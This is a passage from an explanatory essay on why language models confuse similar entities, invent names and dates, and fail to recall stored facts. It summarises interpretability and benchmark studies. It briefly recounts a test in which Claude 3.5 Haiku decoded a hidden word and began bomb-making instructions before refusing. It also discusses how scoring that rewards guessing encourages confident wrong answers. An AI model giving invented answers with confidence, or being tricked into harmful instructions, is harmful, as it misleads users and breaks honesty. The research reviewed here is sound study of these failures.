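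The sizes fit less well if we put these similarities into the formula. A million identifiers would have an *S* of about 200,000 (0.45² × 1,000,000) and 10,000 name-like places about 5,000, yet the identifiers caused less forgetting. Perhaps much of the 0.45 reflects something that nearly all inputs share and that has little effect on recall.

Some evidence also supports the role of the margin. In the first experiment, facts that the model had answered correctly under only some prompts lost about 21 points, compared with about 13 for facts it had answered correctly under every prompt. The first group presumably has smaller margins.

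Kaplan and colleagues also measured drift, or how far the vectors for known places moved during training. They calculated it as one minus the cosine between a place's original and later vectors at a middle layer. Drift rose to about 5% early on in every condition, as the model learned the question format. It stayed there with identifiers but rose to about 11% with name-like places. The known and new places moved apart, and the known places also shifted relative to one another. Real training is therefore more complicated than the example, in which Milan's key stays still and only its scores change.

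They propose self-distillation as a remedy. They train the model briefly on known facts and keep a frozen copy. For the rest of training, they penalize the model when its output probabilities move away from the copy's. In the first experiment, this reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned 93% of the new facts, compared with 95% without the penalty. Drift stayed near 5% even with name-like places.

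The penalty worked about as well when it covered only the 76 most probable tokens at each position, but covering 76 random tokens gave no benefit. This suggests that the damage is mostly among plausible competing answers. Penalising changes to the weights helped much less, probably because it limits all changes, whether or not they affect similar entities.

Updating only the attention weights also prevented most of the forgetting, but the model learned just 1% of the new facts. That is a little surprising for a Qwen model, if recall in that family relies more on attention. A model may recall old facts with one part and store new ones more easily in another.

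Self-distillation also helped with more ordinary training data. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses, standard fine-tuning ended 7.4 points below the highest factual accuracy seen in any run, while self-distillation ended 1.7 points below it. The test had only 229 questions, so each answer counted for 0.4 points.

All these results concern facts that small models lose during fine-tuning. The basic pattern also held in a 7B and an 8B model, but the tests of overlap used only the 1.5B model and one type of fact, the country a place is in. The forgetting score counts lost answers, so it doesn't show whether Milan's new country came from the most similar invented city.

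During pretraining, the long first stage in which models learn most of their facts, text about Milan also keeps turning up, which gives the model many chances to undo damage from facts about other cities. During fine-tuning, Milan may never come up again. So the experiments support the idea that key overlap also causes the confusions we see in pretrained models, but they don't prove it. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) reports that, in models that had already finished training, smaller angles between internal representations went with more errors when a model had to combine two facts or recall a fact in another language. This suggests that overlap matters outside fine-tuning, although these errors are not confusions between similar people.

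### Rare entities

If repetition repairs the damage, the damage should be worst for entities that seldom appear in training text. We can show this in the associative memory by giving each fact a strength, which the version by Kaplan and colleagues doesn't do. Suppose the fact about Milan has half the strength of the fact about Athens because training text mentioned Milan less. For Milan, Italy then scores 0.5 and Greece still scores 0.6. The model wrongly answers Greece, the country of the better-known city, even though it has learned nothing about Bergadena.

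Models make more errors about obscure entities. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, about 14,000 questions about entities of widely varying popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. Accuracy rose with popularity for almost every type of question. On the 4,000 least popular questions, three models of very different sizes scored only 15% to 19%. Larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on popular entities. These models are long out of date, so the pattern is more useful than the rates.

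PopQA doesn't show that models confuse rare entities with similar ones, since a model can also answer wrongly when it has no relevant fact to draw on. When a question had few possible answers, models often gave the most common one, such as red for a colour. They also seemed to guess some attributes, such as nationality, from the form of a name. If a model gives an obscure Italian physicist the birthplace of a famous one, the answer alone doesn't show whether it mixed up the two people or guessed a likely city for an Italian physicist. The model's internal activity may help distinguish these cases, because Hochman and colleagues cite work in which the vector at the end of a name indicated how much information the model had about the entity.

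### Names and attributes

A model may have stored a fact about an entity but fail to recall it when the question uses a different name for that entity. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models the same questions using different names for the same entity. They took the names from Wikipedia redirects, alternative titles that lead to an article.

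Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" for Jack Back, a Guetta pseudonym. It also answered "actor" for the baseball player Stan Coveleski when the question misspelled his name as "Covaleski". Sometimes the less usual name worked better. The model answered that José García Castro played baseball, but correctly gave soccer for his nickname, "Pepillo II". The baseball answer was a semantic illusion if a nickname counts as a fair rewording.

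In a preliminary test of Pythia-12B with 14,489 pairs of names, switching names changed whether the answer was right in 23.7% of pairs. The counts imply that the model got wrong about 40% of the questions it had answered correctly under the article's main title. Across the 13 models, changes in spelling, capitals or accents mattered least, while aliases and abbreviations mattered most. Initialisms such as NYT for *The New York Times* were especially hard. Larger models were often more consistent, but none was fully consistent.

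This looks like a failure in the first step of recall. "Jack Back" and "David Guetta" have little in common as text, so the model has to learn to produce similar keys for them. If it hasn't, it doesn't retrieve the fact when asked, even though the fact is stored. Nishida and colleagues did not examine the models' internal activity, so this is only an interpretation.

Their counts of names in training text suggest that facts carry over from one name to another to some extent. Among alternative names that were about equally common, models did better when the entity as a whole appeared more often, though the partial correlations were weak, between about 0.07 and 0.15. Models can also make the opposite error and take a name to mean someone else, but this was rare in Wang and Song's tests of near-miss names on recent commercial models.

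Entities can also have similar attributes. For *ALCUNA* (Yin, Huang and Wan, 2023), the researchers invented species by changing some properties of real ones. The "Alcuna", for example, is based on the alpaca and the vicuna. The researchers put the new species' properties in the prompt and asked about properties they had changed or removed. Three small open models made more errors when the new species shared more properties with its real parent. ChatGPT's accuracy hardly depended on the similarity.

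Names had a smaller effect. The open models scored only slightly lower when a new species' name was one character away from its parent's than when it was a random string. Adding the parent's properties to the prompt lowered the score of one of these models, ChatGLM-6B, from 41% to 25%, compared with 35% when Yin and colleagues added an unrelated species instead. The gap between these two conditions was about two points for Vicuna-13B and zero for Alpaca-7B.

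The prompt contained the facts, so this was not a closed-book test. But it covered something the Bergadena experiments did not, because Kaplan and colleagues varied only the names. ChatGPT's result suggests that a strong enough model can distinguish similar things, at least when the prompt describes them.

### Does a memory organised by meaning have to confuse things?

Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Price of Meaning* that some interference is unavoidable. A memory organised by meaning puts related things close together, so learning about one can help with another. But things that are close together also compete at recall. The researchers argue that the arrangement that makes a memory useful therefore also makes it forget things and recall things it never stored.

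It is fairly safe to say that keeping the representations of related items close together is useful. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) quotes an older version of this claim from Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, who argued that perpendicular representations of related features would remove automatic generalisation. When Barman and colleagues made 500 stored vectors perpendicular, the interference disappeared, but accuracy at finding the nearest related item fell to zero.

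Their claim that interference is unavoidable rests on theorems about one class of memory, in which an item's score depends only on how well its vector matches the query. In one of these theorems, the chance of still being able to retrieve an item is

*R* = exp(−*μ*Λ)

where *μ* is the share of new items that land close enough to compete with it and Λ is the expected number of new items so far. If one new item in 10,000 lands that close, *R* is 37% after 10,000 new items and less than 0.01% after 100,000. However small *μ* is, *R* approaches zero if new items keep arriving forever.

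A trained language model differs from this in at least two ways. Its training ends, so the number of facts doesn't grow without limit. Also, the formula gives the chance that no competitor has landed close by, but a close competitor doesn't always change a language model's answer. In the Bergadena example, interference reduced Italy's lead over Greece by 0.46, which was enough to overturn a margin of 0.4. With a margin of 0.5, the same interference would not have changed the answer, and the model would still have placed Milan in Italy.

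Models may have enough dimensions to store many facts without mixing them up. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), a one-layer transformer memorised random facts by combining all of a subject's attributes in one vector. A small feed-forward network then selected the requested attribute. The number of dimensions that is enough for this grows with the logarithm of the number of subjects, so going from a thousand subjects to a million only about doubles it. Real entities resemble each other in ways that random facts do not, so this result can't rule out interference between them.

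Barman and colleagues accept that their theorems prove that interference exists but not how large it is. They also list ways to avoid it, such as adding an exact record or an outside checker. The amount of interference can vary a lot. For example, self-distillation removed most of the forgetting that Kaplan and colleagues measured, even though similar names were just as similar at the start.

Barman and colleagues used PopQA to study facts stored in a model's weights. For each question, they counted how many sentences in a sample of Wikipedia were close to it in meaning. Qwen2.5-7B answered every question correctly when there were fewer than 50 such sentences, but only 25.7% when there were 50 to 200 and 11.3% when there were more than 1,000. The researchers take this as evidence of interference in the weights.

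The evidence is weaker than it looks. A perfect score is very unusual on PopQA, where GPT-3 scored 35% overall, so the first group probably contained very few questions. Barman and colleagues counted neighbours with a separate embedding model, a program that turns text into vectors, so the counts may not reflect which entities have overlapping keys in Qwen. They also don't mention controlling for popularity or question type, both of which affect accuracy on PopQA. A better test would ask the same type of question about equally popular entities and compare accuracy between those with many close neighbours in Qwen's own representations and those with few.

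## Why models give a name when they do not know

When a model does not know the answer, its response usually still has the right form. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none of them searched the web. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year 2002. DeepSeek and Llama gave two other titles, with the years 2005 and 2007. All three titles would suit a computer scientist, but they are wrong, and so are the years. The dissertation dates from 2001.

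Newer models make the same kind of error. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked models what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT, by then running GPT-5, answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Both answers fit the initials but are wrong.

### The question sets the kind of answer

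A question indicates what kind of thing to name even when the model has nothing stored about the entity. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They studied its features, which are patterns of internal activity that go with a recognisable concept. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered Austin. When the researchers suppressed the features for Dallas, it named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, it gave something that was not a capital. The model therefore seems to work out what kind of thing to name partly separately from which one to name, so it still has the kind when the entity's name brings up nothing.

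The model is then more likely to give a common name of that kind. Suppose that in training text about Italian physicists, 20% of the birthplaces are Rome, 10% are Milan and the rest are hundreds of smaller towns. A model that has learned only this about an obscure Italian physicist should give Rome a probability of about 20%. Rome is the best guess, although it would be wrong four times out of five. A model that always outputs the most likely answer will output Rome every time. If it samples from its probabilities instead, the answer will vary, as it did when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai.

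A model can also answer "I don't know", but it probably rarely does so at first, because people who write about a physicist's birthplace generally know it, and those who don't tend to leave it out. Developers therefore add examples of declining to answer in later training. Google's report on its Gemma 2 models, for instance, mentions data that encourages refusals to reduce hallucinations.

### Signals of familiarity

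A model needs some internal signal that it lacks a fact to decline at the right moment. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such signals in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models for attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the cases in between. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's vectors into features, to compare how often each feature was active on known and unknown names.

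Some features responded almost only to one group, and the best of these, in the middle layers, worked for all four types of entity. One was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Lucky guesses could have put some entities in the wrong group, but the features also behaved as expected on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

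Ferrando and colleagues next tested whether these features affect the model's behavior. They asked the chat version of the 2B model 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the "unknown" feature to its vectors at the end of the name and of the question. The model declined to answer almost every time, whatever the type of entity. When they removed that feature's direction from the weights, refusals fell sharply. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it otherwise declined to discuss.

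The added vectors were about twice as long as the ones they modified, so this experiment alone shows only that a large addition can cause refusals. The effect of removing the direction is better evidence that the model normally uses it. Both effects were weaker in the 9B model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers had found the features in the base model, the version before chat training, which suggests that chat training linked refusals to a signal that already existed.

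The features also affect recall. The attention heads that carry an attribute from the name to the answer attended more to known names than to unknown ones, and adding the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to a known name. So if the model answers a question about an unfamiliar name anyway, the name may have little influence, and the model would then give an answer that is common for that kind of question.

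Models use this signal poorly when asked whether they recognise a name. When asked "Are you sure you know" a player or film, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards yes even for unknown entities, and adding the "unknown" feature for known ones only lowered that preference. In a related model, Gemma 2B, a different feature separated right from wrong answers with a ROC-AUC of 73% among the questions the model answered. This feature was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as the cause of a fire that is still under investigation.

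### A refusal that a familiar name switches off

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a group of active features leads the model to say it has too little information. When a question names someone familiar, such as Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress this default group, and the model answers. The model does not know the name "Michael Batkin", so the default features stay active and it declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model said quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

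According to Anthropic, the same thing can happen without intervention when the model recognises a name but has nothing else stored about the person. The known-entity features can still switch off the refusal, and the model then produces a plausible answer.

A model can recognise a name without having learned a particular fact about the person. Adam Kalai's name is on many papers, so a model may well recognise it, but his birthday may appear nowhere in the training text. Similarly, Ferrando and colleagues counted a basketball player as known if the model got two attributes right, even if it had not learned a third. A signal that registers only that a name is familiar will then let the model answer questions about all three.

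A model may also have trouble stopping once it has started an answer. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.5 Haiku decoded a hidden word, began to give bomb-making instructions, and refused only after finishing a grammatical sentence. That test concerned a harmful request, but a model that has written "The dissertation is entitled" is under similar pressure to supply a title.

These results come from selected cases in one small model. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are successes. They traced most of the steps in a replacement model that is easier to read but copies the original imperfectly. Changing Claude's features and seeing its answers change is stronger evidence, but it can't show how often a misfire of this kind explains a wrong answer.

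### When the signal comes too late

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the same decision in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured it just before the model writes its first token, using the scores that the model gives to possible tokens:

margin = score of the best token that starts an answer − score of the best token that starts an abstention

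A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which makes the best answering token about 26 times as probable as the best abstaining one (*e*^3.25 ≈ 26). The sign of the margin correctly predicted whether the models would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average ROC-AUC of 81%, so the models had some information about which questions they could answer. But zero is a poor cut-off, because 27% of the unanswerable questions had a positive margin, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

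Nguyen and colleagues then identified the attention heads and feed-forward networks that affected the margin most, typically about 5% of the total. Those that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to overcome the existing preference for answering. Amplifying the first group tenfold almost eliminated abstentions on answerable questions, whereas amplifying the second group even a thousandfold hardly reduced answers to unanswerable ones. A small classifier that read the activity of both groups was right 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the margin. Some of the information is apparently lost when the model adds their outputs together.

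This doesn't fully match Anthropic's account. Claude 3.5 Haiku starts with a tendency to refuse, which familiarity removes, whereas these models start with a tendency to answer that caution is too weak to reverse. The difference could come from the models or from the questions. None of the three question sets tests whether a model has a fact about an obscure person. One contains questions with no definitive answer, and the other two supply passages that don't contain the answer.

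### Facts that appear only once

Pretraining pushes models to guess even if the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as an example. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can't work it out.

Suppose the training text states birthdays ten times. Eight of the statements are about famous people whose birthdays appear repeatedly, and two are about people whose birthdays appear only once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing gives a two in ten chance that the next statement will be about someone new. If many of the facts in a sample appear only once, the sample has probably missed many others like them.

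A base model gives a date wherever the training text would give a birthday, even for a person it has never seen. With 365 dates to choose from, it will nearly always be wrong about such people, so its error rate on birthdays should be at least about 20%. It could memorise both of the birthdays that appeared once and still make these errors, because those birthdays are used only to estimate how many people it has never seen.

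For facts without a pattern, the theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the number of once-seen facts divided by *N*, the number of training examples, and *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities depart, overall, from the frequencies in the text. With *s* at 20%, *E* at 364, a hundred million examples and perfect calibration, the floor is 18%. With a million examples it is only about 8%. If a question has ten possible answers, the second term alone is 22%, which is more than *s*, so there is no floor. The argument therefore applies best to dates, names and titles, and gives no floor for errors on true/false questions.

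The proof relies on a link between producing statements and classifying them as valid or invalid. An earlier version, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not cover prompts or abstentions. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments largely confirm the relationship between facts seen only once, calibration and errors.

Facts that appear only once in the training data don't account for every invented answer. Models have often made up references to books and articles, even though real ones are usually mentioned several times, in bibliographies and on authors' web pages. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing titles. Interference between similar entities could be part of the reason.

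Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits guarantee some baseline rate. Kalai and colleagues argue that this holds only for base models. They give the example of a program that looks up a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic and otherwise says "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use. The example shows that a system can avoid false statements, but not how many correct answers a useful model would have to give up to do so.

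### What a guess is worth

Later training could teach models to abstain, but developers mostly judge them by tests that reward guessing. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of answering a question correctly. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs *L* points. The expected score of a guess is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Abstaining scores zero, so guessing has a higher expected score when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). If errors carry no penalty, this threshold is zero, and any guess that might be right is better than abstaining. For example, guessing a birthday at random scores 1/365 of a point on average. The table shows the expected score of guessing at four levels of confidence.

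| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Guess only above | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

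They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They ran the test once as usual and once with an instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers count. The last column gives the score with a penalty of one point per error, which can be calculated from the first two columns.

| | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
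| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |

o4-mini answers more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, although it also makes almost four times as many errors. The instruction to guess reverses their order on accuracy. The results also show that GPT-5-mini had mostly chosen well when to abstain. Without the instruction, 43% of its answers were right. When it was told to guess, the share of questions it answered rose by about 62 points, but its share of correct answers rose by only 5.8 points, so roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was right.

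Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. They tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using a method in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, this method lowered all four models' accuracy, with Grok 4's falling from 49% to 36%. When the question stated a penalty of one point, the method improved every model's score, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question. The method also did better when the question stated that there was no penalty, but for that test the researchers changed it to pick the better of the two answers, so the result isn't directly comparable.

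Stating the penalty alone didn't make the models cautious enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the extra method, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely tell chatbots how sure they want an answer to be. A model that adjusts well to a stated penalty may therefore still guess too much in ordinary use.

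Kalai and colleagues argue that improving accuracy will not eliminate the problem, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find, so no model will reach 100%. Their experiments show which models a scoring rule favours, but not how much of today's guessing the rule has caused, and other parts of training could contribute. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* points to reward models, which score answers during training and may favour confident detail over accuracy. It also argues that models lack any mechanism for estimating what they don't know. That seems too strong given the familiarity features in Gemma 2, though it is fair to say that models use such signals badly.

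### How often current models guess

Some newer tests count wrong answers separately from abstentions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and reports three figures for each model:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, which include partial answers and abstentions.
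- The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54 against Fable's 46. The figures marked with an asterisk are approximations derived from the published ones.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | 59%* |
| Wrong | 22%* | 5%* |
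| Partial or unanswered | 10%* | 37%* |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | 69%* | 11% |

Fable's hallucination rate of 69% covers only the questions it fails to answer correctly. On those, it gives a wrong answer about two times in three, and otherwise abstains or answers in part. Whether Fable or Gemini is better depends on how heavily errors count. Fable scores higher if a wrong answer loses less than about half the points a right one gains. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, Fable would score about 2 points per hundred questions and Gemini about 45.

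A model that knows little can also have a low hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the current test, 4%, but it is not among the top three by net score, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, so a model evidently doesn't have to be large to learn to abstain.

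Tests like these often ask directly for facts that a model doesn't have, such as a person's birthday. A model that chooses what to write, as in an encyclopedia article, can leave those facts out. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, had GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with one on the engineer Vannevar Bush and following the links that the model itself produced. They checked a sample of claims against Wikipedia and selected websites. In a random sample of subjects, the evidence supported 68.4% of the claims and contradicted only 1.2%. The same model answered 20.8% of SimpleQA questions wrongly.

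The remaining 30.5% of claims had no evidence either way. Their share rose from 4% in articles one link from the starting point to 43% in articles six links away, while the share of contradicted claims stayed at or below 2%. Saeed and Razniewski describe the main problem as missing evidence rather than error, but invented details are also hardest to refute when the subject is obscure. GPT-5-mini's error rate in these articles could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%, depending on how many of the unverifiable claims are false.

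## Facts a model has stored but does not state

A model that gives a wrong name may never have learned the right one, or it may have stored the fact and failed to recall it. A larger model or more training text can supply a missing fact, but if the fact is already stored, the remedy is a better way to recall it.

Some answers marked wrong are correct. In *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) asked open models 19,137 general-knowledge questions and accepted only exact matches. "Marble" was therefore wrong for the material of the Washington Square Arch, because the expected answer was "Tuckahoe marble". When they restricted Llama 3.1 70B to names from a list of candidates, its F1 score rose from 32.3% to 46.0%. F1 combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of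 all correct answers that it gives. But the list also rules out many wrong answers, so better wording can't explain the whole gain.

### A test for stored facts

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade answers, since it can accept different wordings of the same answer. Their test, WikiProfile, covers 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each linking two entities. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money.

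To test whether a model has stored this fact, they show the model the start of the band's Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name. The passage says that three former members of the band Friends Again formed Love and Money, and it ends with the words "along with bassist". In one task the model continues the text, and in the other it reads the same passage and answers a question about the bassist.

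They ask the model four questions to test whether it can recall the fact without the passage. The answer to two of them is the bassist, and the answer to the other two is the band Paterson formed with the three others. In each pair, one question is worded like the article and the other as a person might ask it.

The model responds eight times to each question or task. Its grade is

*g*(*q*) = correct responses / (correct responses + incorrect responses)

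The grade leaves out partial answers and abstentions. With five correct responses, two incorrect and one partial, for example, it is 5/7, or 0.71. Calderon and colleagues then apply two rules:

- The model has encoded, or stored, the fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for at least one of the two tasks with the passage.
- The model knows the fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for all four questions without the passage.

When a model doesn't know a fact, this is a recall failure if it has stored the fact and an encoding failure if it hasn't. The models answer the four questions both with and without reasoning, which means writing out intermediate text first. They do the passage tasks only without reasoning.

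The table shows the results for 13 models, all from 2025. The columns "Stored, not recalled" and "Not stored" show the failures that remained when the models could reason. The last column, calculated from those two, shows the share of these failures that were due to recall. The table leaves out the few facts (at most 3.2%) that a model had not stored but could still answer by reasoning.

| Model | Recalled directly | Recalled only with reasoning | Stored, not recalled | Not stored | Failures due to recall |
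|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 1.6% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.2% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 2.5% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.4% | 13.0% | 18.1% | 2.5% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 19.2% | 26.9% | 8.4% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 6.8% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.0% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 43.5% | 20.3% | 19.0% | 14.0% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% | 4.1% | 83% |
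| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 14.6% | 28.1% | 14.9% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 23.1% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.6% | 7.4% | 32.8% | 35.3% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 56.7% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 85.2% | 13% |

The strongest models failed mostly because they did not recall facts they had stored. Gemini 3 Pro had stored about 98% of the facts but failed to recall about one in nine of them even with reasoning. The smallest Gemma model mostly lacked the facts.

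The largest Gemma model stored more facts than the smallest and was also much better at recalling them. Recall failures fell from 91% of stored facts in the 1B model to 41% in the 27B model. Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger adds stored facts but does not necessarily improve recall, because recall failures rose from 13% to 32% of all facts. But that share can rise even when recall improves, because a model can only fail to recall facts it has stored, and the larger model stored more of them.

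The two rules also make it more likely that a result will count as a recall failure. A model needs only one success out of two to count as having stored a fact, but four out of four to count as knowing it. A model that always names Paterson as the bassist but misses the band in one wording therefore has a recall failure. The passage may also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to choose answers that were hard to guess. Using cut-offs other than 0.5 changed the percentages but not the overall pattern.

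The facts come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training data. So the results don't measure how often models lack facts that appear in few documents, such as Adam Kalai's birthday. Missing knowledge may well cause a much larger share of the errors about such facts.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Even on Wikipedia, models recall facts from obscure pages less well than facts from popular ones. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 84.6% from the popular pages and 63.3% from the obscure ones. The gap in recall was larger than the gap in storage for all 13 models except the three smallest Gemma models.

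This fits the associative memory described earlier, in which the fact about Milan was stored but a stronger fact about Athens outscored it. A passage full of related details could strengthen the right answer enough to outscore the wrong one. WikiProfile doesn't examine what happens inside the models, though, so it can't show that similar entities caused the failures.

Recall also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked for the entity that comes second in the article, such as the bassist, but 74% when asked for the one that comes first, such as the band. Earlier research called this problem the reversal curse. In multiple choice, reversed questions were no harder, and for nine models they were easier. The models therefore seem to have some link in both directions, though a model could also choose the right option merely because it is the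 most familiar.

Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between the two wordings of each question in 104 comparisons. Semantic illusions, the errors that some rewording corrects, can still occur because the comparisons measured overall success. One wording could work for some facts and the other for an equal number of other facts.

### What reasoning recovers

Reasoning recovered many of the stored facts that the models couldn't recall directly. In the models trained to reason, the share recovered ranged from about 42% in the two Gemini 2.5 models to 64% in GPT-5. Because GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 aren't trained to reason, Calderon and colleagues prompted them to reason step by step, which recovered 34% of these facts in GPT-4.1 and 21% in Gemma 3 27B.

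Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 points for obscure pages and 11.3 for popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which almost closed the gap between the two question types.

Reasoning may help by making the answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right by chance. That doesn't fit the models trained to reason, which became right more consistently. It fits the Gemma models better, since prompting them to reason made at least one correct answer more likely but consistent success less likely. Models could also use reasoning to work out an answer from other facts, but it recovered at most about 20% of the facts that a model had not stored, so it seems mainly to help with recall.

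Reasoning can also help a model recall simple facts, such as a birthplace, though it is less obvious why, since they need no working out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models with reasoning switched on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 factual questions and measured the share of questions with at least one correct answer. This share was higher with reasoning, however many answers they sampled, and in some cases almost doubled for Qwen3-32B. The models were therefore very unlikely to produce some correct answers without reasoning. Questions that needed several steps did not clearly benefit more than simple ones.

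Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. Each token a model writes before answering gives it another pass through its layers. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose, even though the filler contains no facts.

| | No reasoning | Filler | Real reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 20.6% | 26.2% | 27.9% |
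| EntityQuestions | 45.7% | 55.4% | 56.9% |

The figures are for a single attempt, where filler gave most of the gain. Real reasoning had a clearer advantage when the model could make many attempts. Writing the phrase once helped less than repeating it, so the gain did not come only from switching the model into its reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit shrank once the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

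The content of the reasoning matters too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had written while reasoning, removed those that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. These facts recovered most of the benefit of reasoning and helped much more than filler of similar length. Without reasoning, the model had named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. When the prompt listed the first nine kings, it correctly named Birendra. This question differs somewhat from asking for a birthplace because it involves counting through a list, but related facts can act as cues in both cases.

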